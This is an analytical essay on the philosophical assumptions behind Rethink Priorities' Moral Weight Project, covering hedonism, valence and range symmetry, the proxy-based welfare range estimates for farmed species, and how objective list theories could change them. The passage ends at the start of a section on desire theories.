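# The assumptions of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project: hedonism, valence symmetry, unitarianism and theories of welfare

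## What the Moral Weight Project measures and what it assumes

The Moral Weight Project was a research programme on how to compare animal and human welfare. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, ran it from May 2021 to February 2023, and the philosopher Bob Fischer of Texas State University led it. The team reviewed evidence on more than 90 traits in eleven farmed species, including pigs, chickens, salmon, shrimp and bees, and estimated how much welfare a member of each species can have compared with a human. To turn those estimates into moral weights, the team assumed four philosophical claims that are open to dispute: utilitarianism, hedonism, valence symmetry and unitarianism.

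### Hens and people on one scale

The project grew out of the need for a common unit for comparing charities among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money. GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and several other organisations in the movement use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. It counts the years of life lost to a disease or injury, plus the years people live with it, with the latter scaled by severity. Averting one DALY saves the equivalent of a year of human life in full health.

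This scheme easily fits a charity that hands out malaria nets, but not a campaign to get hens out of cages. The obvious shortcut is to score the hen as if she were a person, and Fischer (2023) tries this in *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted*. A broken femur scores about 0.3 on the DALY scale, where 1 is worst. Most hens in conventional cages have fractures of the keel bone, the ridge of the breastbone. On that basis, a year in a cage should score at least 0.3, as bad as losing roughly four months of healthy human life. Campaigns against cages are also cheap, and there are very many hens. Fischer cites Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who reported in 2016 that if a year of chicken life counts the same as a year of human life, such campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Two later models that Fischer set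 to the same equal weighting gave figures of about 5,000 and of 30,000 to 45,000.

Many effective altruists think this arithmetic must be missing something. Doubt about whether chickens feel anything is too small a correction, because someone only 60 per cent confident that they do would cut the figure by less than half. Perhaps a hen's welfare counts for less than the same amount of human welfare, a view known as hierarchicalism, which a later section discusses. Or perhaps the hen has less welfare at stake, so that her fracture should score 0.00003 instead of 0.3, to use Fischer's example. The Moral Weight Project set out to estimate the size of this difference in welfare, if there is one.

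The units also differ. A DALY measures health rather than welfare, and a person in perfect health can be miserable with grief. Animal welfare scientists try to measure welfare, but they score an animal against what is good and bad for its own species. Stress hormones, or the time an animal takes to resume normal feeding, help to rank states within a species. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023), a journal article from the project, starts from the fact that such rankings do not carry over from pigs to chickens, so they cannot show whether docking a piglet's tail is worse than trimming a chick's beak. Browning (2023), a philosopher outside the project, likewise writes in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that no established method exists for comparing welfare measures even between individuals, since the same data support more than one conclusion.

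Before the project, some funders had used a "moral weight discount" to convert chicken welfare into DALYs. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* points out that this practice is ambiguous about whether the rate reflects when people *are* indifferent between helping chickens and saving a year of healthy human life, or when they *ought* to be. A survey can answer only the first question, and the funders were asking the second.

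Rethink Priorities began work on the problem in 2020, when its researcher Jason Schukraft produced five reports. One covered theories of welfare and moral status, one ways of estimating differences between species, two the possibility that some animals have more experience per second than others, and one the intensity of feeling. In the last, dated October 2020, Rethink Priorities (2020) judged that humans and other mammals probably share a roughly similar range of intensity, but noted that no good objective measure of intensity yet exists. The Moral Weight Project took over this work in May 2021. Its results appeared in a series of nine online posts, starting in October 2022, and then in Fischer's *Weighing Animal Welfare* (Oxford University Press, 2024).

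### Welfare, welfare range and the neutral point

Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the individual living it. An individual's *welfare range* is the difference between the best (positive) and worst (negative) welfare it can have at a time. Its *capacity for welfare* is its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. An animal that has half the human welfare range and lives for 10 years has one sixteenth the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80.

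Rethink Priorities compares welfare to water and individuals to buckets of different sizes. A bigger bucket can gain or lose more water, but its size does not make it matter more. For most purposes, the project sets lifespan aside and estimates welfare ranges, because funders usually compare effects over a fixed period, such as a year in a cage for a hen and a year of illness for a person.

A welfare range measures the distance between its two ends, not where a given hen falls between them. Placing the hen requires the *neutral point*, the welfare level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. The DALY framework in effect puts every human life above that point, since it doesn't allow for states worse than death. The project adopts this convention for humans but doesn't extend it to animals. Fischer thinks many chickens on intensive farms plausibly have lives that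 are bad for them on balance. The project left it to others to estimate how far below neutral a caged hen lives.

The project defines the "best" human state in the range as the average welfare of the average human in full health. Better moments, such as Fischer's example of holding one's newborn child, count towards that average but do not set the top of the scale. The top is set this way because averting a DALY gives someone an ordinary healthy year, and a healthy year then fills the positive part of the range by definition. If the top were the greatest joy a human could feel, a healthy year would fill some unknown fraction of the positive part, and nobody could say how many DALYs a change in a hen's life is worth. The best state for a chicken is likewise the average welfare of an average healthy chicken.

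This solves the accounting problem but conflicts with how the project defines the range elsewhere. *The Welfare Range Table*, Rethink Priorities' post presenting the evidence on traits, sets the ends of the range at the most intense good and bad states an individual can have. Fischer (2023), in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, also describes the estimates as comparisons of peak intensity, but says that the human "best" is the average and presumably lies below the most intense pleasure humans can feel. The two readings give the same ratio between hen and human only if an average healthy day stands in the same proportion to the extremes for both, which may be roughly true but is a further assumption.

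### Three theories of what makes a life go well

This leaves open what welfare consists of. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, and the example of a false friendship shows how they differ. Suppose Anna's closest friend privately despises her but pretends to like her for years. Anna never finds out, and her days feel exactly as they would have with a true friend.

According to *hedonism*, welfare depends only on valenced experiences, meaning those that feel good or bad to the one who has them. Anna's experiences are the same whether or not she is deceived, so on this view the deception does not reduce her welfare.

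According to *desire-satisfaction theory*, welfare depends on whether one's desires are fulfilled. Anna wanted a friend who cared about her and does not have one, so on this theory her life goes worse, even though she will never feel frustrated.

An *objective list theory* names several things that are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys them, typically friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure. On this view, Anna is worse off because she lacks a real friendship and is wrong about something central to her life, and she would be worse off even if she had never cared about having friends. In a comment to a reader, Fischer says that knowledge can be depressing and love taxing, but the list theorist still holds that they add value to a life.

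The theories differ less over a hen with a broken keel bone. Her pain is bad according to hedonism and any list that includes pain, and if she wants it to stop, it also frustrates a desire. The theories differ again over how much more welfare a human could have. On a typical list, many animals cannot attain many of the goods, so their welfare ranges look smaller next to ours. A simple hedonism counts those goods only as sources of feeling, and Fischer expects it to yield much smaller differences between species. The project finds that the choice of theory changes its estimates by less than tenfold, a finding discussed in a later section.

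### The four assumptions

Rethink Priorities states its assumptions at the start of the sequence. Utilitarianism is the view that one should maximise expected utility, which the project equates with welfare. Under hedonism, welfare depends only on positively and negatively valenced experiences. Under valence symmetry, good and bad experiences of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts. Under unitarianism, equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

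| Assumption | What it contributes | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Makes the intensity of pleasures and pains the only thing to compare | Intensity covers only part of the welfare range, and the rest needs its own estimate |
| Valence symmetry | Puts pleasure and pain on one scale | Intensities alone no longer fix the size of the range, since a pain might count for more than an equally intense pleasure |
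| Unitarianism | Lets a unit of hen welfare count the same as a unit of human welfare | Welfare needs a further weight for whose it is, or of what kind, before anyone can add it up |
| Utilitarianism | Turns "this option produces more welfare" into "choose this option" | Equal gains in welfare no longer show that a funder should be indifferent |

The first two rows concern what welfare is, and the last two concern what to do about it. Utilitarianism is already impartial in its usual form, but unitarianism also rules out versions that maximise a weighted total in which, for example, human welfare counts double.

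Valence symmetry is easy to confuse with *range symmetry*, another simplification the project makes. Range symmetry is the assumption that the best possible state is as far above the neutral point as the worst is below it. Someone can accept valence symmetry, holding that equally intense pleasures and pains matter equally, but reject range symmetry because they think a chicken's worst pains are far more intense than its best pleasures.

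The project did not defend the four assumptions at any length. The introductory post lists them, notes that there are familiar arguments on both sides, and says, "We won't discuss such arguments here." The team made the assumptions to get something done, because fully answering when one ought to be indifferent would mean working through many combinations of moral views, then rival ways of acting under moral uncertainty, and then the uncertainty about those. The journal article from the project likewise adopts hedonism "for simplicity". Hedonism was also practical, because animal welfare scientists increasingly lean towards some form of it and much of the evidence is already framed in those terms. Fischer told a reader that the team assumed range symmetry "purely to simplify the project", since it lets one define the worst state as the negative of the best, and he agreed that the assumption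 was controversial.

None of that is a reason to believe the assumptions, and the project does not present it as one. The results are therefore conditional on the assumptions, and a reader who rejects them has not yet been given an argument for them. The project does argue that rejecting an assumption changes the results less than people expect. The introduction to the Oxford volume follows its section on assumptions with one titled "Why Some of the Assumptions Matter Less than Someone Might Think".

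### A claim about pain and a claim about value

Without the four assumptions, the project only compares how strong feelings can be, such as a hen's pains and pleasures relative to a person's. In *New Open Access Book*, a post announcing the Oxford volume, Fischer frames the project's headline result this way, saying that many farmed animals can probably have pains that are not that much less intense than human ones. He says he stands by that claim, but he calls moral weights something more ambitious and says the estimates become moral weights only "given certain (controversial) assumptions".

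"Not that much less" is a loose phrase and should not be read as "nearly equal". When the estimates came out in January 2023, Fischer gave a credence of 0.65 to the proposition that humans and the farmed vertebrates have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of one another, given hedonism and given that the animals are sentient. The team inferred the intensities from *proxies*, observable traits that serve as indirect evidence of how intense an animal's experiences can be, such as signs of complex decision-making or a rich emotional life. It is debatable whether those traits track the intensity of pain, and someone who accepts hedonism could doubt the headline result for that reason alone.

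One can also accept the result but reject the moral weights. Someone who thinks love and knowledge make up much of the human good may agree that a hen's worst pain is close to a human's worst pain, but deny that her welfare range is close to a human's. A hierarchicalist can accept the welfare range too, and then discount the hen's welfare. And someone who believes we owe more to people than to animals, regardless of the totals, can accept every estimate and still choose to fund malaria nets.

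Fischer relies on this separation in *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*. He imagines a finding that chickens and humans can have roughly the same welfare at any given time, and points out that it has no practical implications without a moral theory such as utilitarianism and many facts about the world. Rejecting the finding because of its implications would be like denying that people die of preventable diseases because admitting it might oblige us to help them. This seems right as a defence of the claim about intensity. It does not defend the moral weights in the same way, because a moral weight is partly a moral judgement, and it is normal to test moral judgements by their consequences.

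Readers can easily lose this distinction when the estimates are in a table. The project's median figure for chickens is about a third of the human value. Fischer has had to explain that this does not make one person worth three chickens, because the figure compares the intensity of experiences at a moment, not the value of lives. A funder who multiplies the number of hens by a third and compares the result with DALYs is relying on all four assumptions and on range symmetry.

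## How hedonism and valence symmetry shape the estimates

Under hedonism, a hen's welfare range depends only on how intense her best and worst feelings are compared with a person's. Nobody can measure this directly, so Fischer and his team looked for traits that should vary with intensity, given some view of what pleasure and pain are for.

### From theories of feeling to a score

Theorists disagree about what pleasure and pain are for. On one view, a feeling carries information in a form that moves the animal to act. On another, feelings give an animal a common scale for weighing a meal against the risk of injury. Others think feelings help animals learn, because an animal repeats what felt good. Fischer did not choose between these views. Each suggests a link between feeling and how richly an animal represents the world, how complex its decisions are and how rich its emotions are. The team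 searched the literature for traits of those kinds, such as parental care, a self-concept and reversal learning (the ability to drop a behaviour that no longer brings a reward and switch to another).

*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* (Duffy), the project's technical document, describes how the traits became numbers. For each species and trait, reviewers gave a verdict between "likely no" and "likely yes", which stands for a band of probabilities ("likely yes" means 75 to 100 per cent). A program picks a probability from the band, uses it to decide at random whether the animal has the trait, and repeats this 10,000 times. If the reviewers found no relevant research on a trait in a species, the trait counts as absent. Traits that the team was confident about count five times as much as the others. The program then applies a formula to the animal's total and divides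 the result by the score of a human, who gets credit for every trait.

The estimates depend heavily on the formula. If an animal has 60 per cent of the weighted traits, a model that adds them up gives it 0.6 of the human welfare range, while a model that cubes the total gives it 0.216. Another model divides the score for feeling-related traits by the score for cognitive traits, so an animal that is cleverer but otherwise the same gets a lower score. The team gave eight models equal weight. The evidence on hens and pigs cannot show which formula is right, because each formula is a guess about how traits translate into intensity.

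This calculation doesn't count variety of feeling separately. People can feel nostalgia or stage fright, and hens presumably can't. Fischer accepts that humans have a much greater variety of feelings, but thinks this probably doesn't matter if hedonism is true. The welfare range depends on how good or bad an individual can feel at a moment, so a new kind of pleasure doesn't widen it unless it is stronger than the existing ones or adds to them. This reasoning assumes that only the intensity of a pleasure matters. Mathison (2018) notes in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* that some hedonists also count a pleasure's quality. On their view, higher-quality human pleasures could widen the human welfare range.

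The variety of an animal's feelings still counts as evidence, because emotional richness is among the traits the proxies track. This is consistent, but it assumes that animals with more kinds of feeling tend to have stronger feelings.

### The January 2023 figures

Rethink Priorities published estimates for all eleven species, on a scale where the human welfare range is 1. Eight of them are below.

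| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |

These estimates reflect both intensity and the probability of sentience, because the team multiplied each species' welfare range by the probability that it feels anything at all. The median probability is about 0.90 for chickens and 0.33 for carp, which accounts for most of the gap between them. A rough check is to divide Duffy's mean welfare ranges, from before she added a model based on neuron counts, by her mean probabilities of sentience. This gives 0.42 for chickens and 0.44 for carp, so if carp feel anything, the models put their range about level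 with a chicken's. The probability for carp is shaky because an earlier survey of sentience had not covered carp or salmon, so Duffy started both from the figures for crabs.

The team also adjusted for the speed of experience. Some animals can see a light flicker at rates where humans see a steady glow, and they may have more experience per second. The team gave a 28 per cent chance that this matters to welfare. The adjustment is one reason some of the upper figures exceed 1.

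The lower figures near zero come instead from a ninth model that Duffy added, which sets an animal's welfare range equal to its share of the human neuron count, or 0.0024 for a chicken. (A later section covers the dispute over neuron counts.) This model has a weight of one ninth and almost entirely determines the 5th percentile. Without it, the 5th percentile for chickens rises from 0.002 to 0.086, while the median rises only from 0.327 to 0.368. The interval for chickens therefore combines eight models that put their welfare range well above zero with one that puts it close to zero, rather than spreading smoothly around a third. Duffy also warns that the intervals cover uncertainty within the method but not the chance that the method itself is wrong.

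The 2024 Oxford volume gives revised mean estimates of 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.24 for carp and 0.27 for shrimp. The mean for shrimp was already 0.19 in 2023, because a few of the simulated values were very high. The older shrimp figure of 0.031 is a median, so comparing it with the new mean makes the increase look almost ninefold.

### Stronger feelings or finer ones

Even a perfect survey of traits would not show whether the traits track intensity. *The acuity problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from August 2026, distinguishes the range of an individual's feelings from their *acuity*, the number of levels of feeling the individual can tell apart. It gives the example of Loïc, who has a full human range but almost no acuity, because he can feel the slight discomfort of a stuffy room and the worst agony but nothing in between.

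The post then describes an ant with two levels of pain. Mild hunger and the fear of drowning are both at level 1, and starvation is at level 2. A mildly hungry ant might risk drowning to reach a leaf on a puddle, because the two pains are equally strong. Evolution could fix this in two ways. The ant's descendants might gain a level between 1 and 2 for the fear of drowning. This is *compression*, which adds distinctions within the same range. Or they might gain a level 3 for starvation, which frees level 2 for the fear of drowning. This is *expansion*, and only expansion makes the worst pain worse. The descendants make better decisions in both cases, so better decisions are evidence of higher acuity and only indirectly of a wider range.

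This is a serious problem for the estimates because complex decision-making is one of the main things the proxies measure. The project's researchers already knew about it. The distinction comes from an unpublished draft by Shevlin, and one chapter of the Oxford volume concedes that there is no particular reason to prefer expansion. Another chapter assumes that intensity grows with the complexity of the choices an animal faces.

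Some reasons to expect a link have been proposed. Very strong pain could distract a simple creature from its other needs, so that an animal obsessed with food forgets to drink. Strong pain might also take more energy to produce. According to the post, however, a starving animal *should* drop everything else, and nobody knows whether severe pain takes more energy than mild pain. Expansion must have happened at least once, when the first feelings appeared, but compression only became possible after that, so the first step is little evidence about the later ones.

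These replies leave the link unproven but don't rule it out. They also don't favour lower estimates for animals, since a hen might feel agony as strong as ours while distinguishing only a few levels of intensity. Even someone who accepts the link needs to know whether intensity rises in proportion to acuity, or much faster or slower. The team had to make this kind of choice, between adding up the traits and cubing the total, without evidence.

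Fischer concedes that the team had no independent way to check its results, and says this is why it included so many proxies. He expects better research on the proxies to change the estimates. For example, if reversal learning turned out to have ten levels and shrimp reached only the second, the estimate for shrimp could change significantly. Such research would show more precisely what shrimp can do, but not whether animals that can do more also feel more strongly.

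### Three kinds of symmetry

Valence symmetry compares feelings of equal intensity, and range symmetry compares the two ends of the range. Travis Timmerman, who wrote the project's report on symmetry, was mainly concerned with a third claim, *axiological symmetry*, which holds that every basic good has a matching basic bad. For instance, if knowledge is good in itself, something like unjustified false belief should be bad in itself. Hedonism easily meets this condition because its only basic good is pleasure and its only basic bad is pain. An objective list theory may not meet it. Mathison, for example, argues that autonomy is good for a person but that lacking it is neutral.

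Range symmetry can fail even if the other two hold, and many people think it does fail for humans. Mathison points out that we cannot imagine a pleasure as intense as the pain of torture. Pleasures also wear off, as a massage does after enough hours, while more burns just mean more pain. Timmerman replies that cognitive biases may explain such judgements. Evolution could have made animals keener to avoid pain than to seek pleasure, and people would then fear the worst pains more than they want the best pleasures, even if the two were equally intense. But he calls range symmetry largely an empirical question and says he would not be surprised if it proved false.

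He is firmer about axiological symmetry, and thinks that exceptions look ad hoc unless someone can argue for them. Mathison replies with G. E. Moore's remark that we have no right to assume ethics is symmetrical just because that would be simpler. Moore seems right, but the dispute barely affects the project's figures, because hedonism has only one good and one bad to pair.

Valence symmetry does affect the figures. The best-known case against it is Jamie Mayerfeld's, which Woodard discusses in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*. Mayerfeld imagines a drug that gives people a joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents, and thinks that providing it would matter less than providing anaesthesia. Mathison agrees that pain counts for more, but worries that the example shows only that the worst pains are more intense than any joy we can picture. He prefers to test pain and pleasure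 separately. Following Mayerfeld, he judges twelve hours of extreme torture to be worse than a lifetime of low-level misery, but twelve hours of euphoria don't seem better to him than a lifetime of mild pleasures. He concludes that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, and that the goodness of pleasure does not.

Suppose a hen's best and worst feelings are each half as intense as a human's. If every pain counts double, the hen's welfare range is still half the human range. But if the badness of pain rises with the square of its intensity, her worst pain is only a quarter as bad as ours. Her welfare range then falls from 0.5 to 0.375, assuming that the worst human state is as bad as the best is good. Mathison's view would therefore lower the estimates for animals, even though it gives extra weight to suffering.

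Valence symmetry may be impossible to test. Woodard tried comparing half an hour in a warm bath with half an hour of being cold, choosing temperatures that made the two seem equally intense. He could not tell whether adding both to his life would make it better or worse. He also suspected that his judgement of intensity already included a judgement of value. If everyone judges intensity this way, valence symmetry is more a way of setting the scale than a discovery about welfare. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* goes further, expressing doubt that pleasure and suffering share a scale of intensity at all.

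Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, looks to psychology instead. In one study he cites, people recorded their feelings for 56 days and reported more negative than positive feeling on days with similar numbers of good and bad events. The philosopher James Griffin had already suggested responding to findings like this by adjusting the scale, since perhaps what we called three units of pleasure was really one.

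Shriver's other argument avoids that reply. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still make facial expressions of enjoyment when they taste sugar, but they no longer try to get it. So pleasure can occur without desire, whereas suffering, he argues, always involves wanting it to stop. This difference may well be real, but a hedonist thinks that desires matter to welfare only through the feelings they bring, so it's not clear why it should make pain count for more. Fischer has allowed that equally intense pleasures and pains might affect welfare differently, and the reason he suggests is that some desire-satisfaction theory might be true.

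### A cage-free campaign in DALYs

Range symmetry matters when a funder converts a hen's gain into DALYs. Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with invented numbers, in which the human welfare range is 100 units and the chicken's is 10, from -5 to 5. A hen in a conventional cage is halfway between neutral and her worst possible state, at -2.5, while a hen in a cage-free aviary is a quarter of the way down, at -1.25. Moving from the cage to the aviary therefore gains a hen 1.25 units for each year she lives there.

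A DALY is worth the positive part of the human welfare range. The project's introductory post follows the DALY convention that no human life is worse than death and puts humans between 0 and 100. A DALY is then worth 100 units, so the hen's gain of 1.25 units is 0.0125 DALYs. The January 2023 post puts humans between -50 and 50, which makes a DALY worth 50 units and the same gain 0.025 DALYs. Both conversions also rely on valence symmetry, since they compare a hen's relief from suffering with a good year for a person.

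The January post then considers a chicken that can suffer nine times as much as it can flourish, with a range from -9 to 1, and returns the human range to 0 to 100. Moving out of the cage now takes the hen from -4.5 to -2.25. The post gives the benefit as 0.225 DALYs, but 2.25/100 is 0.0225. The misplaced decimal point makes the benefit look nine times as large as the 0.025 DALYs under the symmetrical range, when it is actually slightly smaller. The comparison also changes the human and chicken ranges at the same time, and the table separates the two changes.

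| DALYs averted per hen per year | Chickens from -5 to 5 | Chickens from -9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans from 0 to 100 | 0.0125 | 0.0225 |
| Humans from -50 to 50 | 0.025 | 0.045 |

The chicken's welfare range is 10 per cent of the human range in all four cases, but range symmetry changes the value of the campaign. To match one DALY, a funder would have to move 80 hens for a year in the top left case and about 22 in the bottom right.

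Fischer says that range symmetry matters less than one might think. This is true if the hen's range leans towards suffering, because the negative part cannot exceed the whole range, so the lean can at most double the result. But a lean towards flourishing can shrink the result by any factor. If the chicken range runs from -1 to 9, the hen gains only 0.25 units, a fifth of the symmetrical figure. The human range can matter even more. If people could suffer nine times as much as they can flourish, with a range from -90 to 10, a DALY would be worth 10 units and the original gain of 1.25 units would count as 0.125 DALYs, ten times the figure in the introductory post.

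## How the estimates change under other theories of welfare

The estimates so far count only feelings. An objective list theory would probably lower the figures for hens, which can have few of the goods on a typical list. Fischer initially guessed that the choice of theory could change the estimates by orders of magnitude. In *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, the third post in the project's sequence, he argues that the change is probably less than tenfold, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare even if they aren't all of it.

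### Tortured Tim

Fischer looks for a single theory of welfare that doubters of the estimates would find plausible and that makes the gap between humans and animals as wide as possible. He chooses an ordinary objective list theory, which counts friendship, love, knowledge, meaningful work and practical skills as well as pleasure. If no plausible theory makes the gap wider, a limit on the gap under this theory also holds for the other plausible ones, but Fischer says little about whether any of them makes it wider.

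Fischer tests how much the other goods could add by imagining Tortured Tim, who is in extraordinarily intense physical pain but still has friends, love, knowledge and skills. He thinks Tim is badly off however valuable those things are. If they outweighed the pain, it would make sense for Tim, considering only his own interests, to live through one more day of torture rather than die a day sooner. Fischer thinks it obviously would not.

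Suppose pleasure and pain run from −h to h. Tim's *hedonic capacity*, the part of his welfare range that comes from pleasure and pain, is then 2h. If he is being tortured but has all the non-hedonic goods, together worth G, his welfare is G − h. If he is still badly off, this is negative, so G must be less than h. The best human state combines the greatest pleasure with all the other goods, so it is worth h + G, which is less than 2h. The whole range, from −h to h + G, is therefore less than 3h, which is less than 1.5 times his hedonic capacity.

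Fischer then raises two problems with this figure. The first is that torture may destroy some of the goods. A man in agony keeps his friends and his knowledge, but he can't exercise much autonomy. If only half the goods survive, we can infer from the fact that Tim is badly off only that half of G is less than h, so G could be almost 2h. The range could then run from −h to almost 3h, which is almost twice the hedonic capacity.

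The other problem is that some things besides pain may be bad in themselves. Tim's torturers have violated him, and that may make his life worse even apart from how it feels. Fischer supposes that every non-hedonic good has a matching bad of equal size. This assumption lowers the worst state to −3h and makes the range three times the hedonic capacity.

| What counts towards welfare | Worst state | Best state | Range as a multiple of hedonic capacity |
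|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain only | −h | h | 1 |
| Other goods, all of which survive torture | −h | 2h | 1.5 |
| Other goods, half of which survive torture | −h | 3h | 2 |
| The same goods and matching bads | −3h | 3h | 3 |

Fischer thinks even a factor of 3 is generous, because Tim seems to be far below neutral. He still allows a factor of 10 "just to be cautious", though he doesn't calculate that number.

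Suppose a chicken has a tenth of a human's hedonic capacity and can have none of the other goods or bads. Under hedonism, her welfare range is 0.1 of a human's. Under the list theory, the human range triples and hers stays the same, so her range is only about 0.03 of a human's, or 0.01 if the human range grows tenfold instead. The same changes would lower the project's median for chickens from 0.332 to about 0.11 or 0.03. It would fall less if chickens can have some of the goods on the list, such as companionship.

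Fischer's limit applies only to the difference that changing the theory of welfare adds, not to the whole gap between humans and chickens. Chickens might have a hundredth of our hedonic capacity, perhaps because the abilities that let people contemplate philosophy also make their feelings stronger, but that gap would already exist under hedonism.

### What torture takes away and what it adds

The step from 2 to 3 has a gap because Fischer adds non-hedonic bads to the bottom of the range but doesn't count the ones Tim is already suffering. If violation is bad in itself, then it is part of why Tim is badly off, and we can learn less from his case about how the goods compare with pain. Fischer's post doesn't calculate this effect, but it follows from his premises.

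Let Tim keep a share g of the goods and suffer a share b of the matching bads. His welfare is then −h + gG − bG. If this is below zero, and g is larger than b, then G is less than h/(g − b). The full range runs from −(h + G) to h + G, so dividing it by the hedonic capacity of 2h gives 1 + G/h. Tim's being badly off therefore shows only that

factor < 1 + 1/(g − b)

With g at 0.5 and b at 0, the limit is 3, as Fischer says. If Tim also suffers a quarter of the bads, it rises to 5. If the list has ten equal goods and ten matching bads, and Tim keeps five of the goods, the limit is 6 when he suffers three of the bads and 11 when he suffers four. A limit of 11 exceeds Fischer's margin of caution. When Tim suffers five of the bads, there is no limit, because they cancel out the goods he keeps, and the pain leaves him badly off however much the rest of the list matters.

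This result doesn't require an unusual theory. Suppose that losing a good brings about its opposite, so that a man who can't exercise autonomy suffers from helplessness, which is bad in itself. Someone who loses half the goods then suffers half the bads. A list theorist could avoid this by agreeing with Mathison that lacking autonomy is neutral. Fischer could also replace the torture with an equally painful illness, since an illness doesn't violate anyone. That would lower b, though perhaps not to zero.

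His judgement that Tim is *very* badly off can also lower the limit. If Tim keeps half the goods, suffers a quarter of the bads and is still at −0.8h or lower, the limit falls from 5 to 1.8. But Tim may seem so badly off partly because of the violation, and if b equals g there is still no limit.

The calculation also assumes that the values of different goods simply add up. Perhaps friendship benefits people only when they can enjoy it. Tim would then get nothing from his friends while the torture lasts, and we could learn nothing from his case about what friendship is worth to someone who is happy.

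The other assumption is that pleasure and pain have symmetric ranges, which the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell questioned in a comment on another post in the sequence. He thinks suffering is very bad but mere pleasure is only mildly good, and that most of what makes a human life go well is something other than pleasure. If so, chickens might be capable of orders of magnitude less positive welfare than people. Fischer replied that if hens can still suffer about as badly as people, the two welfare ranges are already most of the way to equal.

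The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that for both hens and humans, the worst pain has a value of −h and the greatest pleasure only 0.01h. Suppose also that the other goods are worth h to a human, which is the most that Tim's case allows if Tim keeps them all. Ignoring non-hedonic bads, the best human life is then about 100 times as good as the best hen life, but the hen's welfare range (1.01h) is still about half the human's (2.01h).

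### Explorers and experience machines

Some readers of the post thought Tim might be doing well. One described a Tim with agonising frostbite on an expedition to the North Pole. His companions are his oldest friends, they have trained for this for years, his fiancée calls every day, and he is keeping a promise to his grandfather. The reader thought this Tim's welfare could well be positive even at that moment.

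Fischer found the example persuasive, but less so as he imagined the suffering getting worse, with uncontrollable shivering and muscle spasms. He also asked how positive Tim's welfare was supposed to be, since barely positive welfare would hardly change the result. This is a good reply, because even if the explorer keeps every good and suffers none of the bads, the factor exceeds 10 only if his welfare is above 8h, eight times as far above neutral as the worst pain is below it.

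The reader answered that the case was not borderline, because his view of the trip would be much the same if Tim were also hungry or had paid $20,000 instead of $10,000. But hunger and a lost $10,000 are minor compared with agony, so this doesn't put the explorer anywhere near 8h. Another reader doubted that someone in extreme pain could chat with his fiancée or think about his grandfather. Part of the example's appeal probably does come from imagining a pain that would still let Tim enjoy the expedition.

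A harsher comment said that most people with terrible lives don't want to die, and that they often object when others call their lives bad. That is a reason to hesitate before calling the verdict on Tim obvious. But many of these people hope for better days or live for someone else, whereas Tim's extra day contains only torture and brings nothing afterwards.

Fischer has also put the case to committed objective list theorists, who told him that Tim's life is well worth living even during the torture. He suspects that they are confusing a meaningful life with one that is good for the person living it. A martyr's life can be full of meaning and still be terrible for the martyr, which is partly why we call it heroic. Fischer may be right, but he concedes that the thought experiment alone won't produce agreement. That is a problem for his argument, which is meant to persuade objective list theorists,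 because those who think Tim's life is going well have no reason to accept the limit.

Robert Nozick's well-known thought experiment, the experience machine, suggests the opposite of Tim's case. The machine gives people blissful experiences of a life that isn't really happening. In the version a reader put to Fischer, Sarah can have perfect bliss in the machine or a moderately good life outside it, with a modest share of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Many people think she would be better off outside. If they are right, a modest share of those goods is worth more to her than the step from mild pleasure to bliss.

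Fischer replied that Sarah's life in the machine would still be good on balance, just as Tim's is bad on balance, so non-hedonic goods matter no more than hedonic ones. This doesn't follow if Sarah merely lacks the non-hedonic goods. Lacking them neither adds to nor subtracts from her welfare, so she would be well off in the machine however much friendship was worth. Her case limits how much non-hedonic goods can matter only if the machine also actively harms her, for example by deceiving her.

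Fischer's later reply is stronger. Suppose Sarah's pleasure and pain range from −100 to 100 and her total welfare ranges from −300 to 300, so the other goods are worth up to 200. In the machine she gets 100, all from pleasure. Outside it she gets 125, with 25 from pleasure and 100 from having half of the other goods. A total welfare range three times the size of the hedonic range is therefore enough to explain why she should stay out.

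The factor depends on how many of the other goods Sarah has. If she gets 10 from pleasure outside the machine and has only a tenth of the other goods, that tenth must be worth more than 90 for her to refuse the machine. All the goods together must then be worth more than 900, and with matching bads the factor is more than 10. But if Tim keeps half of those goods and suffers no bads, he gets more than 450 from them, against 100 of pain, and is very well off. Anyone who thinks Tim is badly off, and that values add up, can't also think Sarah should refuse the machine for a tenth of the goods.

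We have some reason to trust the judgement about Tim more, because people who imagine entering the machine may be thinking of the family they would leave or the people they could no longer help, while the question is only about Sarah's own welfare. Her refusal also widens the gap between species only if hens lack what she refuses to give up. If that is contact with reality, hens have it too.

Joel Tan, who researches which human causes do the most good, made a broader objection. He values freedom, achievement, love and life itself, and thinks that if these weigh enough and animals can't have them, a healthy human year could be worth far more than an animal's. Tim's case limits how much life itself can be worth, because Tim is alive throughout the torture. It limits the value of freedom and achievement much less, because the torture may take them away. Fischer replied that even with a factor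 of 100, campaigns for hens would still look very good in many calculations. His reply concerns funding, which a later section covers, and gives no reason to think the factor is below 100.

### Counting desires

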